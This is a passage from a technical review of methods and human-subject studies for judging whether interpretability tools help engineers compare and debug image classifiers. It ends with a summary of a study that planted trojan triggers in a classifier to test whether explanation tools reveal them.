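The planted tests also avoid the problem of how much output a user has to read. In the pink-square test, the researchers knew which class to open, but an engineer comparing two models on all of ImageNet doesn't. At ten concepts per class, the two models have 20,000 concepts between them. Reading them at 30 seconds each would take about 167 hours, more than four working weeks. RSVC computes a comparison of this size in about 20 hours on one desktop machine.

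Thirty seconds is also probably too short for a concept that comes with three grids. Kondapaneni and colleagues found that raising the number of concepts per class disproportionately increases the number of dissimilar ones, so asking for more detail makes the problem worse.

RDX produces only three or five grids in each direction because its developers wanted a small set for users to look at. But they ran it on only a few classes at a time and on about 5,000 images at most. Covering 1,000 classes in groups of three, with ten grids per group, would produce about 3,300 grids and take nearly 28 hours to read. Someone could choose a few groups instead, but would then find differences only where they already suspected them.

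An engineer could rank the concepts and read only the top of the list, but this would probably miss much of the difference between the models. RSVC scores each concept's importance by raising its strength from zero to its actual value in small steps and measuring how the class score responds. The engineer could then start with concepts that have high importance in one model and low similarity to the other, but there are few of these. Most concepts have a similarity above 0.6, and Kondapaneni and colleagues conclude that the models differ mainly through many concepts of medium similarity and medium importance acting together. A ranking that treats each concept separately would put most of those in the middle of the list.

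Importance to the model also differs from importance to the engineer. Suppose, with invented figures, that one concept is decisive for recognising a rare antelope. It matters in 0.1% of users' photographs, and switching models changes the answer in half of those, or 5 per 10,000 photographs. Another concept has a modest effect on the model's scores but appears in 20% of photographs, and switching changes the answer in 1% of those, or 20 per 10,000. The importance ranking puts the antelope concept first, even though more answers change in photographs with the other concept. The ranking also doesn't show whether the changed answers are improvements or how serious each mistake is. To find out, the engineer needs labelled photographs from the product. The engineer could use the same photographs to make the table of error rates that the list has to beat.

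### Private dictionaries

A newer approach builds the distinction between shared and unshared concepts into the dictionary itself. *Universal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes how to train one set of concepts so that embeddings from any of several models can be used to reconstruct those of any other. Zhu and Luo (2026), in *Learning a Unified Cross-Model Semantic Dictionary via Gated Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*, go further. Their method, GB-SAE, first brings all the models' embeddings to the same length and passes them through one encoder. A learned gate then divides each concept's activity between a dictionary that all the models share and a private one for each model. For model i, the embedding a_i is approximately

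a_i ≈ z_shared D_shared + z_private D_i

where each D is a dictionary and each z gives the amounts of its concepts. The private dictionary D_i is in effect a list of what is peculiar to model i.

On three well-known vision models, the shared part and the private dictionaries together recovered about 60% of the variation in the embeddings. The shared part alone recovered about 54%, so the private dictionaries added about 6 percentage points. A difference that matters to an engineer could easily lie in the 40% that neither recovered.

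Zhu and Luo also tested whether the concepts affect a classifier's answers. When the classifier used only the ten most influential shared concepts for each image, it gave the same answer as with the full reconstruction in 62% to 88% of cases, depending on the model. Agreement fell to between 26% and 48% when those ten were removed. This is good evidence that the classifier uses information in the shared concepts. The private concepts had much weaker effects, which fits the purpose of the method but gives little reason to expect a valuable difference list.

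The division into shared and private also depends on a training setting. Zhu and Luo say nobody has a principled way to choose this setting, and none of these scores would show which choice gives the more useful list.

### Human labels without human readers

Some image collections already come with detailed human labels. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) use such labels to score a sparse autoencoder "without requiring user studies". One collection they use describes birds by 312 attributes, such as wing colour or belly pattern.

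Klotz and colleagues treat each concept as on or off in each image and match each attribute to the concept that fits it best. Sparse autoencoders often split one attribute across several concepts, so the method can combine up to three concepts and count the attribute as detected if any of them is on. A larger dictionary gets more matches by chance, so they subtract the score of an untrained autoencoder of the same size.

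A match could still be a coincidence. If striped birds mostly sit on branches, a concept for branches will match the label "striped". Klotz and colleagues therefore used an image generator to make pairs of photographs that differ in a single attribute, for example the same bird with a plain and a striped belly. They then checked whether the matching concepts switched on or off as they should:

score = Δ_add − Δ_remove

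Here Δ_add is the average change in the concepts for the added attribute, and Δ_remove is the average change in the concepts for the removed one. If the concepts for the added attribute switch on in 40% of the pairs and those for the removed attribute switch off in 30%, the score is 0.4 − (−0.3) = 0.7. A concept for branches would contribute nothing, because the branch stays the same.

They also ran a simple check that several popular proxy scores failed. A score that measures interpretability should be higher for a trained autoencoder than for an untrained one or for random numbers. One widely used score, which measures how similar a concept's top images are to each other, was nearly the same for all three. Another was higher for the untrained autoencoder than for the trained one. Only the matching score and the score from edited images passed on both collections.

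Even those two scores often conflicted. For one type of autoencoder on the bird images, larger dictionaries matched the labels better but responded much worse to the edits. On everyday scenes, the correlation between the two scores was close to zero or negative, depending on how the team did the matching. Tuning a tool on the first score alone could therefore make it worse on the second. Klotz and colleagues recommend using dictionaries of moderate size and reporting both scores.

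They call the evaluation "human-grounded", but in Doshi-Velez and Kim's terms it is functionally grounded, because nobody performs a task with an explanation and labels from people serve only as the standard. Experiments in which people score sparse autoencoder concepts directly are a separate kind of evidence. The method also can't give a higher score for a concept that the labels don't cover. If nobody labelled fences, finding a concept for animals behind fences doesn't raise the score, so the score leaves out the unsuspected differences for which a list would be most useful.

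### Descriptions written and marked by AI

The RSVC and RDX teams judged ChatGPT-4o's descriptions of their grids only by reading them. In *Automatic Interpretation of Visual Concepts*, Meissen, Bouzid and colleagues (2026) tested such descriptions more rigorously. An AI model is given images in which a concept is active and others in which it isn't, and writes a short description of the concept. An AI model then uses the description to predict which images in a new set activate the concept. If the description is accurate, these predictions should be right.

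They tried this on computer-generated faces, tissue samples from cancer patients and satellite images. With good settings, the descriptions scored about 65% to 71%, where guessing gets 50%. The best settings varied by dataset. More example images helped on all three, but images with one feature edited out helped only on the faces. On the tissue samples, the edited images made the descriptions worse, probably because it is unclear what a tissue image should look like without a pattern that fills it.

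For the tissue and satellite images, descriptions based on the most strongly activating images scored about 6 points lower than those based on a broader range, which bears directly on how tools choose images for their grids. Meissen and colleagues mention a concept for pale staining that might be most active on empty slides, which are pale but show no tissue. A grid of the top images for that concept would then be full of empty slides.

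They also checked their scoring method on facial attributes whose correct names they knew. The correct names scored 88% and the automatic descriptions 85%, so a good description can score well. A score of 70% for an unknown concept is harder to interpret. The description may be poor, the concept may have no short description, or the AI model may be bad at detecting it. GPT-4.1 did the scoring and most of the description writing, so it could also have made the same mistakes about some images both times. Even an accurate description doesn't help an engineer choose a model if the concept is irrelevant to that choice.

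*Discovering Divergent Representations between Text-to-Image Models* (Dunlap, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2025) presents CompCon, a tool that directly describes differences between models that generate images from text. It doesn't apply directly to the engineer's classifiers, but an engineer could use output in this form because it gives both a difference and the circumstances in which it occurs. For example, CompCon found that PixArt tends to add flames when the text mentions strong emotions, while another model doesn't.

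CompCon first has a language model compare pairs of image sets and suggest what appears more often in one than in the other. It checks the suggestions with an automatic measure of how well a phrase fits an image. Then it guesses which kinds of text produce the difference, generates new images from such texts, and revises the guess according to how often the difference appears. This last step resembles the falsifiable prediction that Lee and colleagues ask for, because the new images can show that the guess is wrong.

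To test CompCon, Dunlap and colleagues planted 60 differences by secretly adding words such as "neon colors" to the texts for one of two image sets. GPT-4o, a language model, scored each answer 1 for a match, 0.5 for a partial match and 0 for a miss. CompCon's best guess at the visual difference averaged 0.60, compared with 0.47 for an earlier method and 0.08 for a language model that worked from captions alone. Because the planted differences began as words, each was certain to have a short description, which real differences between models may not have. GPT-4o also helped to invent the differences and served as CompCon's language model, which may have made the task easier than it would be with differences from elsewhere. Dunlap and colleagues suggest that developers could use the tool to decide which model to deploy, but they tested only whether it finds the differences.

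### AI models in place of participants

The marking in both studies comes close to using an AI model as a simulated participant. When GPT-4.1 predicts from a description where a concept is active, it does the kind of simplified task that Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed for people. Replacing people with a model would let researchers test hundreds of versions of a tool in a day, but it is unclear whether the results would be the same.

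Dunlap and colleagues checked GPT-4o's marking on one narrow task, deciding whether an answer such as "striped window blinds" matches "venetian blinds". Three people marked 25 of CompCon's answers using the same rules as GPT-4o. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they agreed with GPT-4o at 0.64 and with one another at 0.67. This is some evidence that GPT-4o judges such matches about as well as another person, though 25 answers is a small sample.

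Judging whether two phrases match is much easier to simulate than using a difference list. An AI model doesn't tire of reading 20,000 descriptions, so it can't show when an engineer would stop. It may not share people's habit of trusting an explanation because it looks convincing, and it may notice patterns in a grid that people miss, or miss patterns that people notice. In the toxic-comment test by Guo and colleagues, Qwen3-14B's accuracy kept rising as it received more concepts, whereas people might have lost track after the third.

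Researchers could check an AI model that simulates a participant by giving it and people the same task, using several tools that differ in quality. If the results put the tools in the same order for both, the model could screen later versions, and people would need to test only the most promising ones. Agreement on one tool would not be enough, since screening has to tell good tools from bad ones.

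If an AI agent will read the list and choose between the models itself, its decisions are real rather than simulated. Researchers can then measure the list's value directly by having the agent choose, with and without the list, between pairs of models whose faults the researchers know. The result would apply to that agent but would not show whether the list also helps an engineer choose better.

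## Experiments on whether people understand what a tool shows

Someone who understands a grid of images should be able to predict something it doesn't show, such as which new photographs contain the same concept. Researchers have tested this with thousands of people, mostly paid participants recruited online. However, people can pass the most commonly used task without understanding much.

### Picking the other image

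The task comes from *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*. A network is made up of units, or neurons, and each responds more strongly to some images than to others. A participant sees nine images that strongly activate a unit on one side of the screen and nine that barely activate it on the other. In the middle are two new photographs, one from each extreme, and the participant picks the one that strongly activates the unit. Random guessing would be correct 50% of the time.

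The researchers wanted to test artificial images that a computer generates to activate a unit in a neural network as strongly as possible, and they included ordinary photographs as a baseline. Participants chose correctly more often with photographs (92% of the time) than with artificial images (82%). They were right 73% of the time with a single photograph and close to chance with no examples. The samples were small, with 10 people in one experiment and 23 in the other. People who knew such networks well did no better than people who didn't, which supports using members of the public for this kind of task.

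Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, repeated the task with nine models, 767 units and more than 1,900 participants. With photographs, participants scored around 80% on every model, and no newer model was easier to understand than GoogLeNet, the almost ten-year-old network used in the original experiment.

Zimmermann and colleagues then made the task slightly harder for two of the models. They took the new photographs from the 99th percentile of a unit's activations instead of the very top, so about one image in a hundred activated the unit even more. Accuracy dropped sharply when the examples were photographs, and almost to chance when they were artificial images. Units that had been easy to understand did not reliably stay easy. The team checked whether the less extreme photographs might reflect a separate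 behaviour of the unit, but the activations tapered off smoothly, with no sign of a second peak.

Passing the easy version shows only that a person reading a grid can recognise extreme examples, and most photographs that reach a product will be far below the 99th percentile for any particular concept.

### Passing without understanding

In 2026, *Capability ≠ Interpretability* reported a control experiment that the task should have included from the start. Julien Colin and three colleagues replaced the nine strongly activating images with images from the middle of the unit's ranking, around 25,000th out of 50,000. Such images reveal almost nothing about the unit, so participants should have scored 50%. They scored 60.0% over 2,480 trials on units from ResNet-50 and 53.6% over 1,840 trials on units from ViT-B/32, a vision transformer. With that many trials, luck is not a plausible explanation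 for either score.

The weakly activating images were still on the screen. As in the corn example near the start of the report, a participant could answer correctly by ruling out the new photograph that resembled them, without knowing what the unit responds to.

This shortcut helped more with one model than with the other, so it distorted comparisons between them. Zimmermann and colleagues had measured 83% for ResNet-50 and 80% for ViT-B/32. ResNet-50 is 23 points above its baseline and ViT-B/32 is 26 to 27 points above its own, which reverses their order. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* presents this as a correction, but the new order depends on subtracting the baselines. Dividing each gain by the distance from the baseline to a perfect score instead gives 23/40 for ResNet-50 and about 26/46 for ViT-B/32, or roughly 57% for both. It is safer to conclude that the original scores couldn't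 rank these two models. Zimmermann and colleagues had already found most differences between models too small to be statistically significant.

### Clicking on a concept and describing it

Colin's team replaced the choice between two images with tasks that participants could not solve by elimination. They tested concepts from sparse autoencoders instead of single units. For each concept, participants saw an artificial image, nine photographs that strongly activate it, and heatmaps showing where the concept is active in each photograph. Some participants then clicked where they expected the concept to appear in a new photograph. Others described the concept in a short sentence and rated their confidence from 1 to 5.

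A heatmap of the new photograph, which the participant doesn't see, determines the score for a click. Let p be the share of the picture in which the concept is less active than at the clicked point, and let m be the share in which it is less active than average. The score is

s = 0.5 p / m, if p is below m

s = 0.5 + 0.5 (p − m) / (1 − m), otherwise

Suppose a concept is active in a small part of the picture, so that activity is below average in 70% of the picture (m = 0.7). A click on a point more active than 94% of the picture scores 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.24/0.3 = 0.9. A click on a point of exactly average activity scores 0.5, which the paper treats as chance.

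A person clicking at random would get a slightly different score, averaging 0.75 − 0.5m, or 0.4 in this example. This average is lower for more compact concepts, so the flaw can't explain why models with compact concepts did best in the experiment. Their lead might instead come from people clicking on the main object, which will often be right when a model's concepts are located on objects, even if people haven't understood the concept. One could measure how much this matters by using the team's own method of substituting uninformative images.

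The plausibility score uses CLIP, a model trained on captioned images, to measure how well a description fits the active parts of the nine photographs. Descriptions paired with the wrong concept have a plausibility score of about 0.19. A second score measures how similar different people's descriptions of the same concept are.

About 440 people took part, and the analysis covers roughly 13,400 responses from the 377 who passed the quality checks. Two of the six models, ViT-S and ViT-B, were trained on labelled images (supervised training). The other four are foundation models, trained on very large collections of images for use in many tasks.

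| Model | Training | Location score (out of 100) | Plausibility | Agreement | Confidence (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | supervised | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B | supervised | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | foundation | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | foundation | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | foundation | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | foundation | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

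All four foundation models did worse than ViT-B, the supervised model of the same size, on every measure except confidence. DINOv2 came last on location and agreement, yet people were most confident about its concepts. The differences in confidence are too small to say that DINOv2 misled people more than the others did. But understanding varied much more between models than confidence did, and a researcher who had measured only confidence would have ranked DINOv2 first.

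The click scores depend on the heatmaps used to compute them. When the team scored the same clicks against heatmaps from another method, ViT-B still scored highest, at 74, but its lead over DINOv2 shrank from 15 points to 9. DINOv3 and CLIP, at 72 each, overtook the small supervised model, at 69. ViT-B's lead over foundation models of its own size therefore seems fairly reliable, but a general claim that supervised models are easier to understand would rest on two examples.

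The best predictor of how well people understood a concept was how compact its active area was. A concept that is active over half the picture is hard to tie to anything specific in it. Neither accuracy on standard benchmarks nor the quality of the sparse autoencoder explained the results. SigLIP's autoencoder recovered 90% of the variation in the embeddings and ViT-B's only 72%, but people understood ViT-B's concepts far better.

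These results matter for difference lists because each list contains grids from both models. If model A is a supervised classifier and model B is a foundation model, the engineer will probably misread more of B's grids than A's but feel no less sure of them. The list could then make B look stranger or less sensible than it is.

### Neurons against dictionary concepts

Dictionary learning is meant to separate the unrelated patterns that a single neuron often mixes together. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024), in *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, tested whether people notice the difference. They showed each of 481 participants either neurons or concepts in the older two-image task, and 392 participants passed the checks.

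The researchers paired each of 80 neurons in ResNet-50 with a concept from the same layer. To find the concept, they took the 300 images that activated the neuron most and used dictionary learning to divide the layer's response to those images into ten concepts. They chose the one that was most often the strongest. These concepts affected the network's output about as much as the neurons did. The researchers checked this because the clearer concepts might otherwise have been ones that the network hardly uses.

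In the first experiment, participants scored 83.5% with concepts and 78.8% with neurons. But the researchers noticed the elimination shortcut here too. In one trial, it was easier to work out that the pattern had nothing to do with monkeys than to find the pattern. For the second experiment, they therefore chose weakly activating images that showed the same kinds of things as the strongly activating ones. The gap widened, with scores of 85.1% for concepts and 76.2% for neurons. In a third experiment, on an older network called VGG16, participants scored 81.5% with concepts and 77.1% with neurons. The advantage of concepts was larger in the later layers of both networks.

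Colin and colleagues reviewed the trials afterwards and judged that their fix had only partly worked. They also built each small dictionary from the images that most activated a single neuron, which is much easier than finding thousands of concepts for a whole layer. Still, all three experiments had results in the same direction. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* also found single neurons harder to interpret than the main directions of variation in AlexNet, another older network.

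The paper's other conclusion, that ResNet-50 is easier to understand than VGG16, is less well supported. The gap between the two models is 3.6 points with concepts and disappears with neurons. In the later control experiment, the shortcut alone produced a gap of 6.4 points between two models, although the images were not matched.

### Predicting the model's answers

Engineers usually care more about what a model will do with a photograph than about a single concept. In another type of experiment, people learn about a model and then predict its answers.

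*Do Explanations make VQA Models more Predictable to a Human?* (Chandrasekaran, Prabhu and colleagues, 2018) used a model that answers written questions about pictures. Each of 280 online workers saw one question, such as "Is it raining?", with 100 different pictures. Some predicted whether the model would answer correctly, and others predicted its exact answer. The first 50 pictures were for practice, and some workers received feedback on them. The last 50 were the test, and no one received feedback.

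People predicted the model's behavior much better if, after each practice picture, they saw what it had actually done. Their predictions of whether it would succeed or fail were right 76% of the time, compared with 63% for people without this feedback. They predicted its exact answer correctly 51% of the time, compared with 21% without feedback. People learned, for example, that the model usually answers "no" when asked whether it is raining, and that it answers "What time is it?" with words like "daytime" rather than a clock time.

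Explanations made no significant difference, whether the researchers showed them with feedback, without feedback, or only during practice. The explanations tested were two kinds of heatmap and a bar chart of the model's confidence in its five most likely answers.

They also trained simple programs to predict the model's failures, and the results help to show why the explanations didn't work. A program that used the five confidence values from the bar chart was right 61% of the time, when always guessing "correct" would have scored 58%. In the terms of Guo and colleagues, the bar chart had little value even for an ideal user. A program that used the heatmaps and the question reached 73%, against 65% for one that used the question and ordinary image features, so the heatmaps apparently contained some useful information that real users couldn't extract.

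The engineer's closest equivalent to feedback is the set of photographs on which the two models disagree. This experiment gives strong reason to expect those photographs to help more than any explanation.

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, found that heatmaps can help people predict a model's answers, but only in some tasks. They recruited 1,150 people. Each participant saw five images with the model's answers, then predicted its answers for seven new images, and did this three times. Depending on the group, the five images came with one of six kinds of heatmap, no heatmap, or a placebo heatmap that highlighted eye-catching parts of the picture without using the model. Nobody saw heatmaps while making predictions, because a heatmap can give away the answer without teaching anything about the model.

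The table shows the share of correct predictions, averaged over the three tests.

| What the model tells apart | No explanation | Uninformative heatmap | Best of six real heatmaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huskies and wolves, by their background | 62% | 59% | 82% |
| Two families of leaves | 75% | 77% | 85% |
| Two species of fox | 60% | 56% | 60% |

The husky model relied on the background, such as snow or grass, which is easy to spot when a heatmap marks it. The participants were unfamiliar with the leaves, and the heatmaps directed them to details such as veins and edges. Half the fox images were ones the model had misclassified, and even the best of six methods didn't help with this set.

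Colin and colleagues think the foxes were hard because the marked areas look much alike in both species, so knowing where to look wasn't enough. They support this with the finding that heatmaps helped less when the marked areas of the two classes looked more alike. Concepts are meant to show what matters in those areas, so it makes sense to test whether they help with such fine distinctions.

No heatmap method was best everywhere. Grad-CAM was far ahead on the huskies but scored below the group with no explanation on the foxes. Saliency, a simple method, helped little on the huskies but was among the best on the leaves. Doshi-Velez and Kim had left open whether proxy scores predict how much explanations help people. The usual automatic score for heatmaps, which measures how much the model's output changes when the marked pixels are removed, didn't predict which methods helped. If anything,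 methods with better scores helped slightly less.

Colin and colleagues also conclude that a wrong explanation is worse than none. Their results only weakly support this, since the uninformative heatmap scored slightly lower than no explanation in two tasks and slightly higher in the third. The results do show that the gains from real heatmaps didn't come from closer attention alone. By contrast, random highlighting produced most of the benefit in the experiment on fake hotel reviews that Guo and colleagues reanalysed.

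Researchers still use the prediction task, now with other forms of explanation. *AtomEx* (2026) gives participants a scorecard that lists image parts and the points each is worth. For one model, a red group is worth 5 points, four other groups are worth 2 each, and the model answers yes when the total reaches 6. The red group plus any other is enough, and so are any three of the others. Participants study the card and six solved examples, then predict the model's answers on new photographs without learning that the model detects beagles. Unlike a grid, the card gives people a rule they can apply to a new case.

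### Ratings in method papers

Papers that introduce a new tool often ask participants for their opinion instead of testing what they understand. *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025), for example, presents a method for generating images that show what a part of a network responds to. In one part of the user study, 58 people rated from 1 to 5 how well a generated image fitted a given word, and VITAL received much higher ratings than competing methods. The researchers acknowledge that the word gives away what the image is supposed to show. In another part, they removed the word, asked people to describe the image, and measured how close the description was to the correct class. VITAL again did clearly better, and this is stronger evidence because participants could get the answer wrong. However, the test still used classes with known names, whereas the concepts in a difference list have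 none.

*Local-Global Sparse Autoencoders for Multiscale Interpretability in Vision Models* (2026) has a similar weakness. Its 32 participants saw an object's name and a heatmap, and said whether the heatmap marked a valid part of that object. For a car, both a tyre and the entire car count as valid parts. A participant can correctly answer yes without knowing whether the concept responds to tyres, to black circles or to anything on a road.

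In a much larger study, Wittenmayer, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *INSIGHT*, had online workers rate how consistent the top images of about 900 concepts were. More than half of the ratings were in the two highest categories. The researchers also mixed in 92 grids of unrelated images and excluded anyone who rated one of these grids above 3 out of 5. The remaining ratings of unrelated grids therefore could not exceed 3, so they don't show how much consistency people tend to see where there is none. Without that baseline, the other ratings are hard to interpret.

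Even careful people can see patterns in unrelated images. When Chandrasekaran and colleagues tried their own tasks, they found it easy to "hallucinate patterns" in the explanations. An engineer looking through a long list of image grids would run the same risk, so excluding study participants who do this makes the tool look safer than it is.

In a separate task, Wittenmayer and colleagues asked workers to name concepts in a word or two. The workers' names were closer to the tool's automatic names than to randomly chosen ones. This result is more convincing than the ratings, because the workers hadn't seen the automatic names.

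Some method papers improve on plain ratings in other ways. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) did not tell raters which method had produced each set of images, and also measured whether their descriptions agreed. It had only four human raters, plus two AI models. Raters can also agree on an inaccurate description. For example, they may all see "circles" in a grid for a concept that responds to all rounded shapes.

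Ratings can also make an automatic score seem better supported than it is. *FaCT* (2025) compares its score for concepts with ratings from 38 people and finds a positive correlation for every person. The score therefore tracks which concepts people find interpretable, but the confidence ratings for DINOv2 are a reason to doubt that it would track which ones they understand.

Tests of understanding can be short. In *Towards Better Generalization and Interpretability in Unsupervised Concept-Based Models* (2025), 72 participants each answered 18 questions, any of which could reveal a misunderstanding. They picked the odd one out of five images, chose another image that fitted a concept, and named concepts or wrote "no pattern".

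More thorough tests of individual concepts take time. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), 21 people worked out what two concepts responded to from five images each, then predicted how active the concepts would be in other images. This took 25 minutes on average. At that rate, 100 concepts would take almost 21 hours. An engineer reading a list wouldn't make all those predictions, but the 30 seconds per concept assumed earlier for reading a full comparison on ImageNet still looks very optimistic for reading the grids correctly.

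It may also matter who takes part. *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (2025) notes that explanations of single neurons are meant for researchers and developers, though it too used online workers. Online workers are probably fine for recognising a pattern, since experts did no better in the original two-image task. They are a less safe choice for judging whether a pattern is relevant to a decision, because that requires knowing the product.

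### From understanding a concept to using it

An engineer who misreads a grid will usually form a wrong hypothesis, so poor results in these experiments count heavily against a tool. But they don't quite rule it out, because a puzzling grid might still lead the engineer to a group of photographs with many errors. Finding those errors would be useful even if the engineer never understood the concept.

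People can click in the right place and write the right description without knowing how a neuron affects the model's output. *Beyond Top Activations* (2026) notes that testing explanations of this effect needs other methods. Suppose the engineer correctly reads one of model A's grids as "animals behind fences". The pattern might help A recognize animals despite the fence, or it might make A confuse one species with another. The first would be a reason to keep A, and the second would be a reason to replace it.

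A concept difference is also a claim about two models, but the participants in all these experiments learned about one model at a time. To test whether people understand a difference, researchers could show them an entry from the list and ask which of the two models will get a new photograph wrong. This would combine the prediction task with the engineer's real question, and the folder of disagreements would be the obvious baseline.

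People who predict a model well may not make better decisions with it. For future work, Chandrasekaran and colleagues proposed testing whether people who had learned to predict their model would also do better when working with it towards a shared goal.

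## Experiments on whether people find a model's faults

To choose well between models A and B, the engineer needs to know what is wrong with each. To test whether a tool helps people find a model's faults, some researchers plant a fault in the model, such as a bias, so that they know what participants should find. Others leave the model unchanged and later check each participant's answer against new images.

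### Two invented animals

*Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?* introduces Two4Two, a program that draws two block-shaped animals called Peeky and Stretchy. Peeky has one pair of legs pulled inwards and Stretchy has the same pair pushed outwards, a difference anyone can learn in a few minutes. The animal's colour, the shape of its blocks, its posture and the background colour also vary. The researchers made two of these attributes correlate with the type of animal. When the position of the legs was ambiguous, red animals were more likely to be Stretchies and blue ones Peekies. When the legs were clearly in or out, Peekies mostly had cubic blocks and Stretchies round ones.

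A model doesn't necessarily learn a bias in its training images, so the researchers changed one attribute at a time and counted how often the model changed its answer. The answer changed for 42% of the images when they moved the legs, 7% when they changed the colour, 4% when they changed the block shape and 3% when they changed the background. The last two figures are close, but changing the shape moved the model's score in a fairly consistent direction, while changing the background moved it up or down at random.

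Participants judged whether each of five attributes was relevant to the model. In the baseline condition, they saw 50 images arranged in five columns by the model's prediction, from Peeky with high confidence to Stretchy with high confidence. The researchers first tested this grid on 50 people to make sure that a tool could improve on it. Only 49% of those who passed the checks recognised that colour mattered.

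In the main study, 240 people each saw this grid, counterfactuals or concepts. Counterfactuals are edited versions of an image that show what would have to be different for the model to change its answer. The researchers extracted the concepts by matrix factorisation, which approximates a table of embeddings as the product of two smaller tables. Participants saw the concepts as rows of example images with the relevant regions highlighted. The table gives the share of correct answers from the 192 people who passed the checks. Guessing would score 50%.

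| Attribute | Relevant to the model? | Baseline grid | Counterfactuals | Concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leg position | yes | 85.9% | 100.0% | 45.8% |
| Colour | yes | 59.2% | 82.3% | 32.2% |
| Block shape | yes | 93.0% | 90.3% | 32.2% |
| Background | no | 95.8% | 79.0% | 18.6% |
| Posture | no | 70.4% | 71.0% | 32.2% |
| All five | | 80.8% | 84.5% | 32.2% |

Scores this far below chance mean the concepts misled people. About 81% of those who saw concepts thought the model used the background, and only 32% thought it used the animal's colour. The written answers help explain why. Many participants expected the tool to highlight all of a relevant feature and nothing else. One reasoned that if the legs mattered, the highlighting would cover just the legs and spine, but in every image it covered at least the whole animal. Like a heatmap, the highlighting also couldn't separate colour from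 shape.

The concepts themselves may have been poor. They correlated only weakly with the model's score (0.21 to 0.34), so the researchers didn't label them as evidence for one animal or the other. Even a perfect reader might have struggled to answer from these rows, and the study can't separate the effect of poor concepts from that of people misreading them. Still, a difference list also consists of example images that share several properties at once, so its readers face the same ambiguity.

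Counterfactuals did no better than the baseline overall. They made the legs and the colour easier to recognise, but they also changed the background very slightly, about a tenth as much as they changed the animal's colour. Twelve people noticed this and wrongly concluded that the background mattered.

Some participants in every group expected a rule to hold for every image. One dismissed colour because both animals appeared in blue. Most people who reasoned this way missed the colour bias, while those who thought in terms of likelihood did better. Concept differences are also tendencies, so an engineer who drops a hypothesis at the first exception will miss real differences.

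The researchers estimated that comparing one tool with the baseline in this way would cost about £1,400.

### Would you sell this model?

People who find a fault may still approve the model. In pilot studies for Two4Two, participants judged a model fit for use even when they knew it was biased.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) studied this kind of approval directly in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*. They asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. Participants saw photographs of dogs, each with the breed the model predicted and a heatmap for that prediction, then rated how likely they were to recommend the model for sale, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely).

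Some models had severe faults. One had been trained on wrong labels, one had lost the trained weights of its top layer, and one had to classify breeds it had not been trained on. Participants rejected all three, and the median ratings for the model trained on wrong labels were 1 or 2. Their main reason was that the predicted breeds were visibly wrong, and they seldom cited the heatmaps.

A model that relied on the background was harder to judge. With two of the three types of heatmap, its median rating was 2, compared with 4 for a sound model. With the third type, both models had a median rating of 3. Most participants noticed that the heatmaps didn't highlight the part they expected, but some recommended the model anyway.

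The study had no group without heatmaps, so it can't show how much the heatmaps contributed to these ratings. Adebayo and colleagues also note that people who knew less about the subject might rely less on predicted labels. An ordinary accuracy test would have caught the models with wrong predictions. Only the background fault was one that people need an explanation to find.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, focused on such faults and added the missing comparison group. A spurious correlation is a link between a cue and a label that holds in the training images but is irrelevant to the task. For example, a model may learn to recognise a condition from a hospital's tag on the X-ray. The researchers called a model faulty if adding the cue to other images made it switch to the linked label more than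 85% of the time, and sound if this happened less than 10% of the time.

They recruited 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, and told some of them that the model might be using such a cue. One group saw only predictions. The others also saw either heatmaps, the training images that had most influenced the model, or the results of TCAV, a method that measures how strongly a model responds to a concept chosen by the user. The table shows the median recommendations on the same five-point scale.

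| What participants saw | Sound model, not told | Faulty model, not told | Sound model, told | Faulty model, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Heatmaps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only people who had TCAV and a warning rejected the faulty model. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the methods is effective when the cue is unknown. The methods may still have a weak effect, because people who had heatmaps or TCAV but no warning gave the faulty model a median rating one point below the sound one, and people who had only predictions did not. But a rating of 3 would be unlikely to stop a release.

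Their automatic tests also revealed a risk of false alarms. When they added a hospital tag to X-rays, the heatmaps for a sound model still highlighted the tag moderately, even though the model ignored it. An engineer who suspected the tag could have rejected a good model on that evidence.

TCAV can test only a concept that someone has already thought of. A difference list is generated without anyone naming the concepts first, so it could in principle include the warning these participants needed. It would also include hundreds of irrelevant warnings, and the study did not test whether people could pick the right one out of a long list.

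### Forks and cicadas

Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, planted 12 faults called trojans in one image classifier. A trojan makes a network give a particular wrong answer when a certain trigger is present. One trojan made the network label photographs containing a fork as cicadas, though it worked only 31% of the time. Other triggers were small stickers, such as a smiley face, or visual styles applied to the whole image, such as the texture of elephant skin.

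The team tested nine tools that generate or assemble images to reveal the triggers that push a network towards a given label. Each of 1,000 people saw images from one tool, or from all nine, and picked each trigger from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. People averaged no more than 50% correct with any single tool. They did best when they saw the output of all nine together, though not by a statistically significant margin. No tool reliably helped people identify the style triggers. People were more accurate than CLIP, which the team also tried in place of participants.

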